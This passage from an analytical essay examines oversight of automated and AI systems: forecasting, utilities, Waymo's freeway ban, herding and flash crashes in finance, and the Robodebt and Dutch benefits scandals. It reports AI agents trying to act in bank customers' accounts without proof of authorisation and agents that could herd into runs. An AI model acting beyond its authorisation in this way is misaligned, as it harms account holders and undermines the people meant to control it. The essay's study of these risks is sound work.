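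The Eyewall's *Recapping the mammoth Blizzard of 2026* (2026) gives a less one-sided account. It also rates the GFS best overall, but reports that ECMWF's AI model did somewhat better than ECMWF's physics-based one. The AI model had shown a strong storm on the Tuesday, lost it that night and recovered by Friday. Despite the doubt, the public had some notice, because federal forecasters had mentioned a possible coastal storm more than six days ahead, according to University of Maryland's *Blizzard Slames Northeast, Smashes Records* (2026). One storm is not enough to rank AI models against physics-based ones, but it does show a drawback of having several models that disagree, which is that someone must choose between them, and choosing takes time.

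Forecasts are worse where there are few weather instruments. Kenyan researchers found that GraphCast's rainfall and temperature errors were roughly twice as large over Africa as over Europe, according to an opinion article in Down To Earth (2026), an Indian environmental magazine. Only about one in ten of the surface stations Africa is required to have reports data in the way global models need. AI does not account for all of the doubled error, because tropical weather is harder to predict by any method. The same article cites an estimate that geography explains about two thirds of the gap in forecast accuracy between rich and poor countries. Wessel and colleagues found that both AI ensembles had worse overall temperature scores than the physics-based ensemble in a region of western Central Africa, but the AI ensembles' largest gains on rare heat were also in Central Africa.

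Missing weather stations weaken oversight as well as forecasts, because nobody can check a rain forecast without measuring the rain that falls. According to the article, a free AI forecast may also remove a finance ministry's last reason to pay for instruments, and errors would then continue unnoticed.

American forecasting is also coming to depend on one company. The National Weather Service is moving the computing for all its models from its own supercomputers to Google Cloud, and expects to have a full-scale environment by the start of 2027, according to FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction*. Google will then supply the computers, the starting point for NOAA's AI models, and the best hurricane model. Banks also face this kind of concentration of suppliers. Officials want the flexibility to shift computing between physics-based and AI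 models, and they are moving in phases to reduce the risk. But an outage or a contract dispute could affect both kinds of model at once, and they are supposed to check each other.

### Advice that people nearly always follow

AI is used to some extent to advise on cloud seeding, in which aircraft or ground burners release particles to encourage rain. Research groups funded by the United Arab Emirates have worked on algorithms that identify clouds worth seeding, but people still decide whether to send a plane.

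Advice of this kind needs little oversight only if the person making the decision refuses bad advice. Suppose a system makes 100,000 recommendations a year to benefits officials, 2,000 of them wrong, and officials accept 97,000 and reject 3,000. If they choose which ones to reject at random, they stop about 60 of the wrong recommendations and throw out about 2,940 good ones. The other 1,940 wrong recommendations take effect, almost as many as if the system had decided alone. Skilled officials could catch all 2,000 errors with the same number of rejections.

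The acceptance rate therefore means little by itself. An inspector needs to know what share of the wrong recommendations officials reject, and can find out by slipping in test cases with known answers or by having experts redo a random sample. If the share is close to zero, the advice works as a decision and needs the same checks as a decision. The share might be that low because officials have little time, they may have to justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and people tend to check a machine's output less than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. Andrew Kruczkiewicz, a researcher at Columbia University, said after the blizzard that "we're so trained to think anything AI is better" (Carrier Management, 2026).

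A high acceptance rate can also be appropriate. If the system is better than the official, most rejections make things worse, and the GFS turned out to be right when New York forecasters hesitated over it. But good average accuracy also gives people a reason to stop checking. If hurricane specialists copied DeepMind's track every time, that track would in practice become the default decision, and they would no longer catch a run that flips. The Hurricane Center might notice, because it scores the model and its own forecasts separately. Most agencies that take advice from software don't keep separate scores.

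Some rules depend on a system's role. An agency can argue, for instance, that its system only advises and so falls outside the US "high-impact" label. Figures on how often staff reject the system's wrong advice would test that claim.

### Power and water

Utilities run pumps, valves and generators with operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which lists uses of AI at each layer of these systems. In the upper layers, models forecast and advise by analysing business data, predicting when a machine will need maintenance, or alerting operators to a fault. Close to the equipment, some modern controllers run small models that control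 it directly, balancing loads or holding a process in a known safe state.

Under the guidance, when AI only makes recommendations, operators can put them through their existing procedure for approving changes. The guidance gives the example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and can read plant data but not change anything, so a bad prediction mostly means replacing a part too early. When AI acts on equipment, the guidance warns that problems can escalate before operators notice. It tells utilities to limit active control by AI without a person involved, and says that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

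A person cannot approve every action of a controller that adjusts equipment many times a minute, so the guidance puts much of the protection in the system's design. Utilities should test the AI away from live equipment first, set limits on safe behaviour, and switch back to conventional automation or manual operation when the AI's performance falls below a threshold. They should send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection into the control network. They should also keep staff in practice, because operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to run a plant by hand.

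Human approval has drawbacks in this setting too. A model's false alarms can cause needless shutdowns, and they distract operators, who may then miss a real fault. Under the guidance, utilities should compare the number of false alarms with the number of true faults, which is sensible because faults are rare. If 1 reading in 10,000 signals a real fault, a detector that catches every fault and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings will raise about 100 false alarms for each true one.

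The guidance is voluntary and gives the agencies no new power to inspect a plant. It lists risks without estimating how often they have caused harm, so it supports caution about active control but doesn't show how large the danger is. According to the guidance, international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, which leaves inspectors without an agreed standard for a water plant.

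### Driverless cars

The software in a driverless taxi directly controls a vehicle among people who never agreed to share the road with it. In California, companies need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which neither runs nor sells the cars and can restrict where they drive. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began freeway rides there in November 2025. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that one of Waymo's engineering directors said at the time that freeway speeds make collisions more severe.

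In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. The company paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It later resumed freeway rides. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

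Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) cites the company's report that, over its driverless miles with passengers, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance. Waymo chose these measures, but federal data also show a favorable trend. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, even though its total in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

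This is the strongest argument against the ban. A rider who cannot take a Waymo on the freeway will probably go in a car driven by a person, and if Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes holds on freeways, the ban will lead to more injuries. But the 82% is an average over all kinds of road. Suppose freeways made up 5% of the miles, and Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets but twice as many on freeways. Their total would be 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.176 of the human rate, which is still 82% fewer. Nothing suggests that Waymo's freeway record is that bad, but the average cannot rule it out.

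The DMV also had reason to act before anyone was hurt. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, as one would expect from vehicles running the same software. Human drivers would be less likely to follow one another past the barriers. Construction crews work close to traffic and could not have escaped a car at freeway speed. The mistake had also come back after Waymo's corrections, so a promise of another software update was weak evidence that it would stop. The order was also narrow and let city rides continue.

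Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The software's driving in those cars is a default decision, because a person can take over. The ban has therefore lowered the software's authority on freeways by one level. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no jurisdiction (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

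The case is fairly good evidence that an outside body can stop a faulty system, since the DMV acted within a week. It is weaker evidence that such a body can get the fault fixed, because the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the engineers who can correct the software work for Waymo. The DMV now requires Waymo to show that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before driverless freeway rides resume.

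## Systemic risk: when sound systems fail together

The three Waymo cars that drove into the same closure shared a fault that an inspector could have found by testing the software on closed roads. Systemic risk, by contrast, is the risk that a whole system, such as a market, fails because of how its parts interact, even though each part works as designed. Finance has the clearest cases, because traders respond to prices and their trades move those prices.

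### How a fall in prices feeds itself

Suppose a pension fund uses software that sells shares as prices drop, to keep losses within the limit its trustees set. For every 1% fall, the software sells $50 million of shares. It takes $1 billion of sales to push this market down by 1%. Traders call a market's capacity to absorb sales its liquidity.

If bad news lowers share prices by 2%, the software sells $100 million of shares. Those sales lower prices by another 0.1%, which triggers a further $5 million of sales. Each round is 5% the size of the one before, so the total fall is 2 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 2.1%. A supervisor who tested this software would rightly pass it.

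If twelve firms use the same rule, the ratio rises twelvefold to 0.6, and the 2% shock becomes a 5% fall. Liquidity then shrinks, because market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell all day, have loss limits too and cut the amounts they offer when prices swing. If $500 million of sales now moves prices by 1%, the ratio rises to 1.2 and each round of selling is larger than the last.

| Situation | Ratio | Total fall after a 2% shock |
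|---|---|---|
| One firm sells | 0.05 | 2.1% |
| Twelve firms sell by the same rule | 0.6 | 5% |
| Twelve firms sell and liquidity halves | 1.2 | No limit until something else stops it |
| Six firms sell and six buy equal amounts | 0 | 2% |

In practice, bargain hunters or a trading halt would stop the fall. But the ratio depends on all twelve firms, and none of them can calculate it because firms keep their trading rules secret. The second premise of the argument for oversight, that checks inside the deploying body do not reliably catch faults, is therefore true here even if every firm checks its own software perfectly. Finding the fault requires someone to examine the firms together.

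### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission published their joint inquiry that September. The crash involved only rules-based programs.

The inquiry traced the fall to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a decline in share prices. At 2:32 p.m. it started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule was sound only if heavy volume meant plenty of buyers.

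High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster. Meanwhile, the buy orders waiting in the futures market shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

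At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and futures prices began to recover. The pause did not cover individual shares, where many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading because prices looked wrong. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their level minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

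People still argue about what started the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the inquiry had not mentioned, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty. The feedback between programs is better established than the trigger, but regulators needed almost five months to reconstruct it from the records of many firms and exchanges.

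### Algorithmic monoculture

The twelve firms in the example happened to have similar rules. Such similarity is much more likely when firms buy the same model or train their own on the same data. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere, which lets one disease destroy the whole harvest.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluators or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that each firm can be better off choosing the algorithm, yet the two together can end up with worse hires than if both had used human evaluators. This can happen without any shock or breakdown, because when both firms use the same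 ranking, a candidate ranked too low at one is also ranked too low at the other.

Suppose three banks each assess the same 100,000 creditworthy applicants by their own methods, and each wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the banks' errors are independent, all three will refuse about 100 of these applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 100,000). Now suppose all three switch to one model that wrongly refuses only 8%. Each bank becomes more accurate, and total wrong refusals drop from 30,000 to 24,000. But the banks now refuse the same 8,000 people, so the number of creditworthy applicants who can't get a loan from any of them rises from about 100 to 8,000, even though an auditor who checked each bank separately would report an improvement.

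Human errors are never fully independent, so the real gap would be smaller. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring shared failure by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In their experiments, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same base model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it.

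Later studies tested models in wider use. Connor Toups, Bommasani and others (2023) studied commercial and research systems for text, images and speech across 11 datasets, and found some inputs that every available system got wrong. When one system improved, it seldom improved on those inputs. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared hundreds of language models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A bank that avoids its competitor's supplier may therefore reduce shared errors less than it expects.

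All of this work concerns judgments about people or test questions, so it does not show that traders who use similar models will sell at the same moment.

### A simulated run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and two colleagues published by the European Central Bank (ECB), simulated withdrawals from a mutual fund with AI agents in place of human investors. The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem, or take their money out now, and the other 20 always stay.

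An investor who redeems gets 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry, and the investors who stay bear that cost. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

(50 − 1.25*W*) ÷ (50 − *W*) × 2θ,

where θ (theta) measures how strong the fund's investments are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Take θ = 0.6. If nobody else redeems, staying pays 1.20. If 20 others redeem, it pays exactly 1, and if all 29 others do, it pays about 0.79. Whether to stay depends on what the others will do.

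Below θ = 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even if everyone stays, so all investors should redeem. Above about 0.76, staying pays more than 1 even if everyone else redeems. Between those values, standard theory allows either a full run or no run. A run in that range is a systemic failure in the sense used here, since every investor acts sensibly and all end up worse off than if everyone had stayed.

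The economists filled the 30 places with two kinds of agent. One kind uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method of a kind algorithmic traders already use. Each of these agents keeps a running estimate of what redeeming and staying have paid at each level of θ. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it chose, moving it one tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random to explore, less often as training goes on. Training lasted 500,000 rounds, and the economists repeated it 25 times.

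The other agents were 30 separate calls to a large language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which received a written description of the game but no training in it. The economists set the model's randomness to zero, ran the experiment three times, and used another language model to sort the reasoning text by its assumptions about the other investors.

| Condition | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
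|---|---|---|
| Investors know θ, and the payoff is certain | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Split between redeeming and staying in the middle range |
| The fund pays double with probability θ, otherwise nothing | All redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Each investor sees a slightly wrong θ | Close to theory if the errors are tiny, too many redemptions if they are larger | Close to theory in both cases |

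The second row matters most for financial stability. The chance of default does not change the average payoff from staying, so in theory it should not affect an investor who cares only about averages. The Q-learning agents still ran from sound funds. If θ = 0.8, staying pays 2 four times in five and nothing otherwise, or 1.6 on average. Each default lowers an agent's estimate of the payoff from staying by a tenth. Starting from 1.6, five defaults in a row bring the estimate to about 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training is long. After that, the agent mostly redeems and rarely collects the payoffs that would correct its estimate. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that is burned once and then avoids even cold stoves. Each agent that leaves also lowers the payoff to those that stay.

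Earlier studies of Q-learning found pricing programs that settled on high prices together, which benefits the sellers. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that the agents here instead coordinated on an outcome that was bad for all of them.

Variations on the experiment support the explanation. When a default returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the same average payoff, the point at which agents stopped running fell by about 0.2, so they were leaving because of the size of the rare loss. Slower learning delayed the runs but did not remove their cause. When the economists let the fund run out of cash, so that the last investors in the queue got nothing, agents kept redeeming up to about 0.95.

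The language model gave differing answers to 30 identical prompts. At θ = 0.55, it sometimes assumed that everyone would settle on the better outcome and chose "stay", and sometimes assumed a coin toss or planned for the worst case and chose "redeem". The disagreement disappeared when the private readings of θ differed slightly, because the model then always assumed that the others would redeem below some cut-off. The theoretical cut-off with these settings is about 0.57.

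These results complicate the idea of monoculture. The Q-learning agents all ended up doing the same thing even though each learned separately from its own estimates, while the 30 language-model agents disagreed even though they were all the same model. A supervisor who only counted how many firms used each supplier would have ranked these two dangers in the wrong order. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on the types of AI that market participants use and how they trained them.

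The simulation has no market price, and the fund loses the same quarter on every sale however much it sells, so falling prices and thinning liquidity cannot feed each other. Each simulation used only one kind of agent, and the economists leave mixed groups and language models that learn from experience to later work. They compared the agents with a theory of investors, not with real people, who also run from sound funds. The language model chose to redeem less often when they removed every mention of funds and investors from the prompt. Its written reasoning is weak evidence of why it chose as it did, because such text can leave out what produced the answer. The study shows that the type of agent can change the outcome of the same game, but it does not estimate how likely a real run is.

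### How much trading AI does now

A common objection is that the danger is still hypothetical. In one survey, only 5% of asset managers gave AI some autonomy over investment recommendations or trades. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

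AI may also steady markets. In the example of the twelve firms, the loop disappears if six buy when the others sell. Firms whose models read different data, or look further ahead, could be those buyers. In a November 2025 speech, Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook said that generative AI in trading could "both increase and decrease financial stability". National Mortgage News' *Fed's Cook sees risk in gen AI-manipulated financial trading* reported her argument that trades are harder for regulators to police when nobody can fully audit the algorithm behind them, but that AI is also improving the detection of manipulation and could make markets more liquid.

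Both points are fair, and the 5% figure is a good reason not to expect an AI-driven crash this year. But it measures autonomy, so it leaves out a portfolio manager who reads a model's analysis and then makes the trade. That manager adds to the same loop if hundreds of others read similar analysis.

Authorities also know little about how similar the models are. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators across countries, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international body. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), most respondents collected data on how much firms used AI, but few collected any on whether AI was making firms' trades move together. Most reporting schemes were voluntary for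 firms, and definitions of AI varied between authorities.

### What central bankers fear and propose

Jonathan Hall, then an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a 2024 speech that trading programs built on deep neural networks could make markets brittle and highly correlated. He wanted firms to test such programs thoroughly, monitor them and keep them within strict risk limits.

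In her June speech, Breeden turned from individual firms to the market. She said that agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify a crisis, so supervisors must ask "whether the system can also observe and contain" what the models do. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate which features of an agent's design produce herding. Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, a description Breeden (2026) rejected in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the tests would focus on herding that deepens sell-offs.

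Barr has made a similar argument since at least February 2025, when he said that agents told to maximise profit might converge on the same strategies (Bloomberg Law, *Fed's Barr Says AI's Speed Presents Risks at Wide Scale*, 2025). His November speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), extended the concern to bank deposits. Agents that watch for better interest rates or signs of trouble could move customers' money before banks or regulators had time to respond. Suppose a sound bank holds 15% of its deposits in cash, and customers with 20% of the deposits use agents that react to the same news. Each agent moves its customer's money to protect it, and the bank runs out of cash within minutes.

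Barr said that large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof that the customer had authorised them. He asked for explicit consent to specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on rules and values, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026). Requiring consent would stop fraud but do little about a bank run, because most customers would consent to an agent that gets their money out first.

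*Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (CNA) reported that 87% of market contacts in the Fed's latest survey named AI as a prominent risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about herding, because the contacts also had in mind cyberattacks, the debt that pays for data centres, and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint.

### A market-wide off switch

Breeden raised, without endorsing it, the idea of guardrails like circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The five-second pause in 2010 supports the idea, since the exchange did not need to know which program was selling, or why. Anand and colleagues likewise recommend safeguards that work whatever type of AI is trading. Such a switch would have to work across markets, because on the day of the 2010 pause shares went on trading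 at absurd prices while futures recovered.

A switch that stopped only AI trading would be harder to build, because someone would first have to tell AI orders from the rest. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, notes that AI agents spread over several platforms and countries often have no single physical off switch. The AI programs may also be the market's main buyers, in which case switching them off would reduce liquidity, as happened in 2010 when firms' own systems stopped.

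Halting everything avoids both difficulties, but people who need cash can't sell, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it comes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the economist Markus Brunnermeier proposes preparing earlier by dividing markets into segments so that a human fallback survives. People would have to keep trading in the human segment on ordinary days, probably at higher cost, or it would have few buyers when the others closed.

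An off switch needs a body that can operate it over many firms at once, but the newest work from the Financial Stability Board (2026), a set of 12 draft sound practices, is addressed to individual institutions. The Board published the draft for comment in June 2026 and plans a final version for October. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), the practices cover matters such as board oversight, the choice of models, data, explainability and human oversight. Better practice at each of the twelve firms could make their rules more varied, if each firm thought harder about its own needs, or more alike, if all followed the same advice.

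### Dependence on a few suppliers

Firms can also fail together because they rely on the same supplier, even if no trading loop connects them. In June 2026 a US export-control directive cut off European access to two AI models. Testing the models' accuracy could not have warned European users, because the cause was a government decision, not a software fault.

A second supplier is the usual protection. If each of two suppliers has an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, both will fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average. That figure does not apply to a legal order if both suppliers are American and one directive can cover both. Europeans could use open-weight models, which can run on their own computers, and accept any loss in quality. But if most banks rush to the same substitute, they will again depend on a single model.

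Concentration extends beyond the models to the computing that runs them. The Financial Stability Board describes large technology companies that provide both, so a bank with two model suppliers may still depend on one company's data centres. The ECB's vice president, Boris Vujčić, has also pointed to financial institutions' reliance on a small group of technology vendors for critical services, EconoTimes reported. Breeden cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted many organisations in 2024. She asked whether important firms should keep completely separate backup systems, or whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's banks have prepared to do since 2022.

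Backups on that scale are expensive, and the case for them depends on how much critical work the models do. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board judged that institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously, with apparently limited use in critical functions. Many of the authorities it surveyed asked firms whether they used AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how critical it was, so most supervisors could not tell whether a bank could operate without it.

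## Contestability: whether people can understand and challenge a decision

People who lose a welfare payment know which agency stopped it and can usually appeal, whereas investors in a falling market cannot identify the one order that caused their loss. Defenders of automated systems often cite this right to appeal when they dispute the argument's second premise, that checks inside the deploying body do not reliably catch faults. They say that if people complain about wrong automated decisions, the agency will learn of faults in the software without an outside inspector.

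Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, understand it, challenge it and have it corrected. This requires the agency to tell the person that it made a decision and that software produced it, and to give reasons detailed enough for them to spot a mistake. The person must also be able to appeal to somebody who can change the result before the delay causes further harm. When an appeal reveals a fault, the agency has to correct it for everyone it harmed, including those who never complained.

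Acting on a successful appeal matters most when a system affects many people. Suppose a faulty rule wrongs 10,000 people, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of understanding the fault, appealing and winning. About ten will win, so appeals will repair only about a thousandth of the harm. But the chance that nobody wins is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If the rule had wronged only ten clients of a local office, the chance of even one successful appeal would have been about 1%. Appeals against a national system therefore help few victims directly but are a very good way to detect a faulty rule, as long as victims can see that something is wrong and the agency acts on the first win.

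### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Its software compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the annual earnings employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match, and the person did not supply payslips or bank statements, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

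Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, loses her job, spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no income, and reports all of it correctly. If her employer's record shows only the annual total, the software averages it to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing. In late 2016 a single jobseeker received about A$529 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce the payment by A$522.60 (0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 746). Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of about A$6,800, when she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings hardly vary, which is seldom true of people who move on and off benefits.

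Officers had previously examined about 20,000 mismatches a year. At the scheme's height in late 2016, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. Bernard Murphy, the Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021, put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had repaid a total of A$751 million.

The early letters did not make clear that the department might rely on an average. People who disagreed had to find payslips up to seven years old, sometimes from employers that had closed. In December 2014, before the scheme started, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department accepted the rulings for those claimants but kept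 sending letters to other people. It did not appeal to the higher level of the tribunal, which publishes its decisions, so Carney's rulings stayed private.

Other warnings failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 without stopping the scheme, and a royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice for the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that the method was unlawful. The department left the advice as a draft. The next year Victoria Legal Aid, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, took a case to the Federal Court for Madeleine Masterton. The Department of Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, which left the judge with nothing to decide. It also wiped the debt of a second client, Deanna Amato, but her lawyers continued the case. In November 2019,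 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that Amato's debt had no legal basis.

In 2020 the Australian government promised to refund about A$721 million collected through Robodebt. A class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation. Evidence at the royal commission later led claimants to challenge that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. She had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

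In April 2022 a new law gave Australian officials discretion over whether to cancel a jobseeker's payment after a missed obligation, but nobody updated the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, the error went undetected until September 2023, when outside lawyers raised it while advising the employment department on something else. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes the likely effect on jobseekers as "profound, if not catastrophic". Jobseekers could dispute whether they had missed an appointment, but whereas Robodebt's victims could see that the sum was wrong, they could not have learned from their own cases that the law now required a further decision.

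Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, unlawfully divided people's earnings between fortnights from about 2003 to December 2020, according to Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report*. This error was older and lasted longer than Robodebt's averaging. The two were separate, although both concerned the fortnight in which income counted.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

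The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past correct and incorrect applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International found that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

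Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. Under the tax office's reading of the law, a parent who was examined and could not prove that payment in full might have to return the entire allowance, so someone missing a €200 receipt could owe €10,000. Families fell into debt for years, and some lost their homes. The government has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000.

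Parents did appeal, but until October 2019 they lost because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the tax office's mistaken all-or-nothing reading of the law. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, claimants won their appeals, but the department did not share what it had learned.

Outsiders uncovered the scandal over several years. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, fought for parents who had used a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and in 2017 the national ombudsman published a critical report on 232 of these families. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, forced the release of internal documents. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry, appeared in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. A parent who received a letter asking for receipts had no way to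 discover that the tax office was using nationality. That came to light through the outside pressure, and in July 2020 the data protection authority, which could demand the tax office's records, ruled that the practice was unlawful and discriminatory.

The model accounts for only part of the harm. The Eindhoven families came under suspicion because officials distrusted their childminding agency, and the all-or-nothing rule would have hurt anyone officials examined. The model made some parents more likely to be examined than others, partly because of their nationality.

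### Australia's home-care algorithm

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool became compulsory in November 2025. One algorithm turns an assessor's entries into the funding level described earlier, and another sets the person's place in the queue. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission from the official who monitors the care system, argues that the first stage of the points rules for funding gives disproportionate weight to physical tasks. Someone who can wash and dress may therefore be put on a path to lower funding before dementia is taken into account. A man who can work the shower but forgets to check whether the water is scalding would look independent at that stage.

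An assessor who sees this cannot correct it. Guidance from May 2025 had let assessors adjust results, according to HelloCare (2025). But the government had already decided to remove that power in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, as officials told the Senate hearing described in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Internal papers released under freedom of information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), show that the manual for November 2025 said assessors "should not use the override function" to change an ongoing home-support level. A second official, the delegate, signs off each result. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae said the delegate goes back through the clinical notes to make sure the inputs are accurate (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive*, 2026).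 Neither the assessor nor the delegate can therefore reject a result that follows from accurate inputs.

The internal papers include a review by the consultancy Taylor Fry of data from 22,002 trial assessments. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a classification for a period before any funding depended on it. It was not asked to assess whether the tool worked well enough to replace a human decision-maker. *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that no outside professional audited the tool's actual results, so nobody independent checked this afterwards.

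Defending the government's removal of the override, Rae said that under the old system some people waited up to ten months for an assessment, while about A$4 billion sat unspent in the accounts of people who had received more than they needed. Garbutt-Young, in *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt*, also describes that sum as wrongly allocated. Rae wants the same rules for everyone, and if assessors could change levels freely, funding would depend on which assessor visited, much as the outcome of an asylum claim depends on who hears it. This is a good argument against unrecorded overrides. But if assessors had to record their reasons, the department could count the overrides, and a cluster of them about dementia would show it which rule to fix. Whether assessors would use the power well is a separate question.

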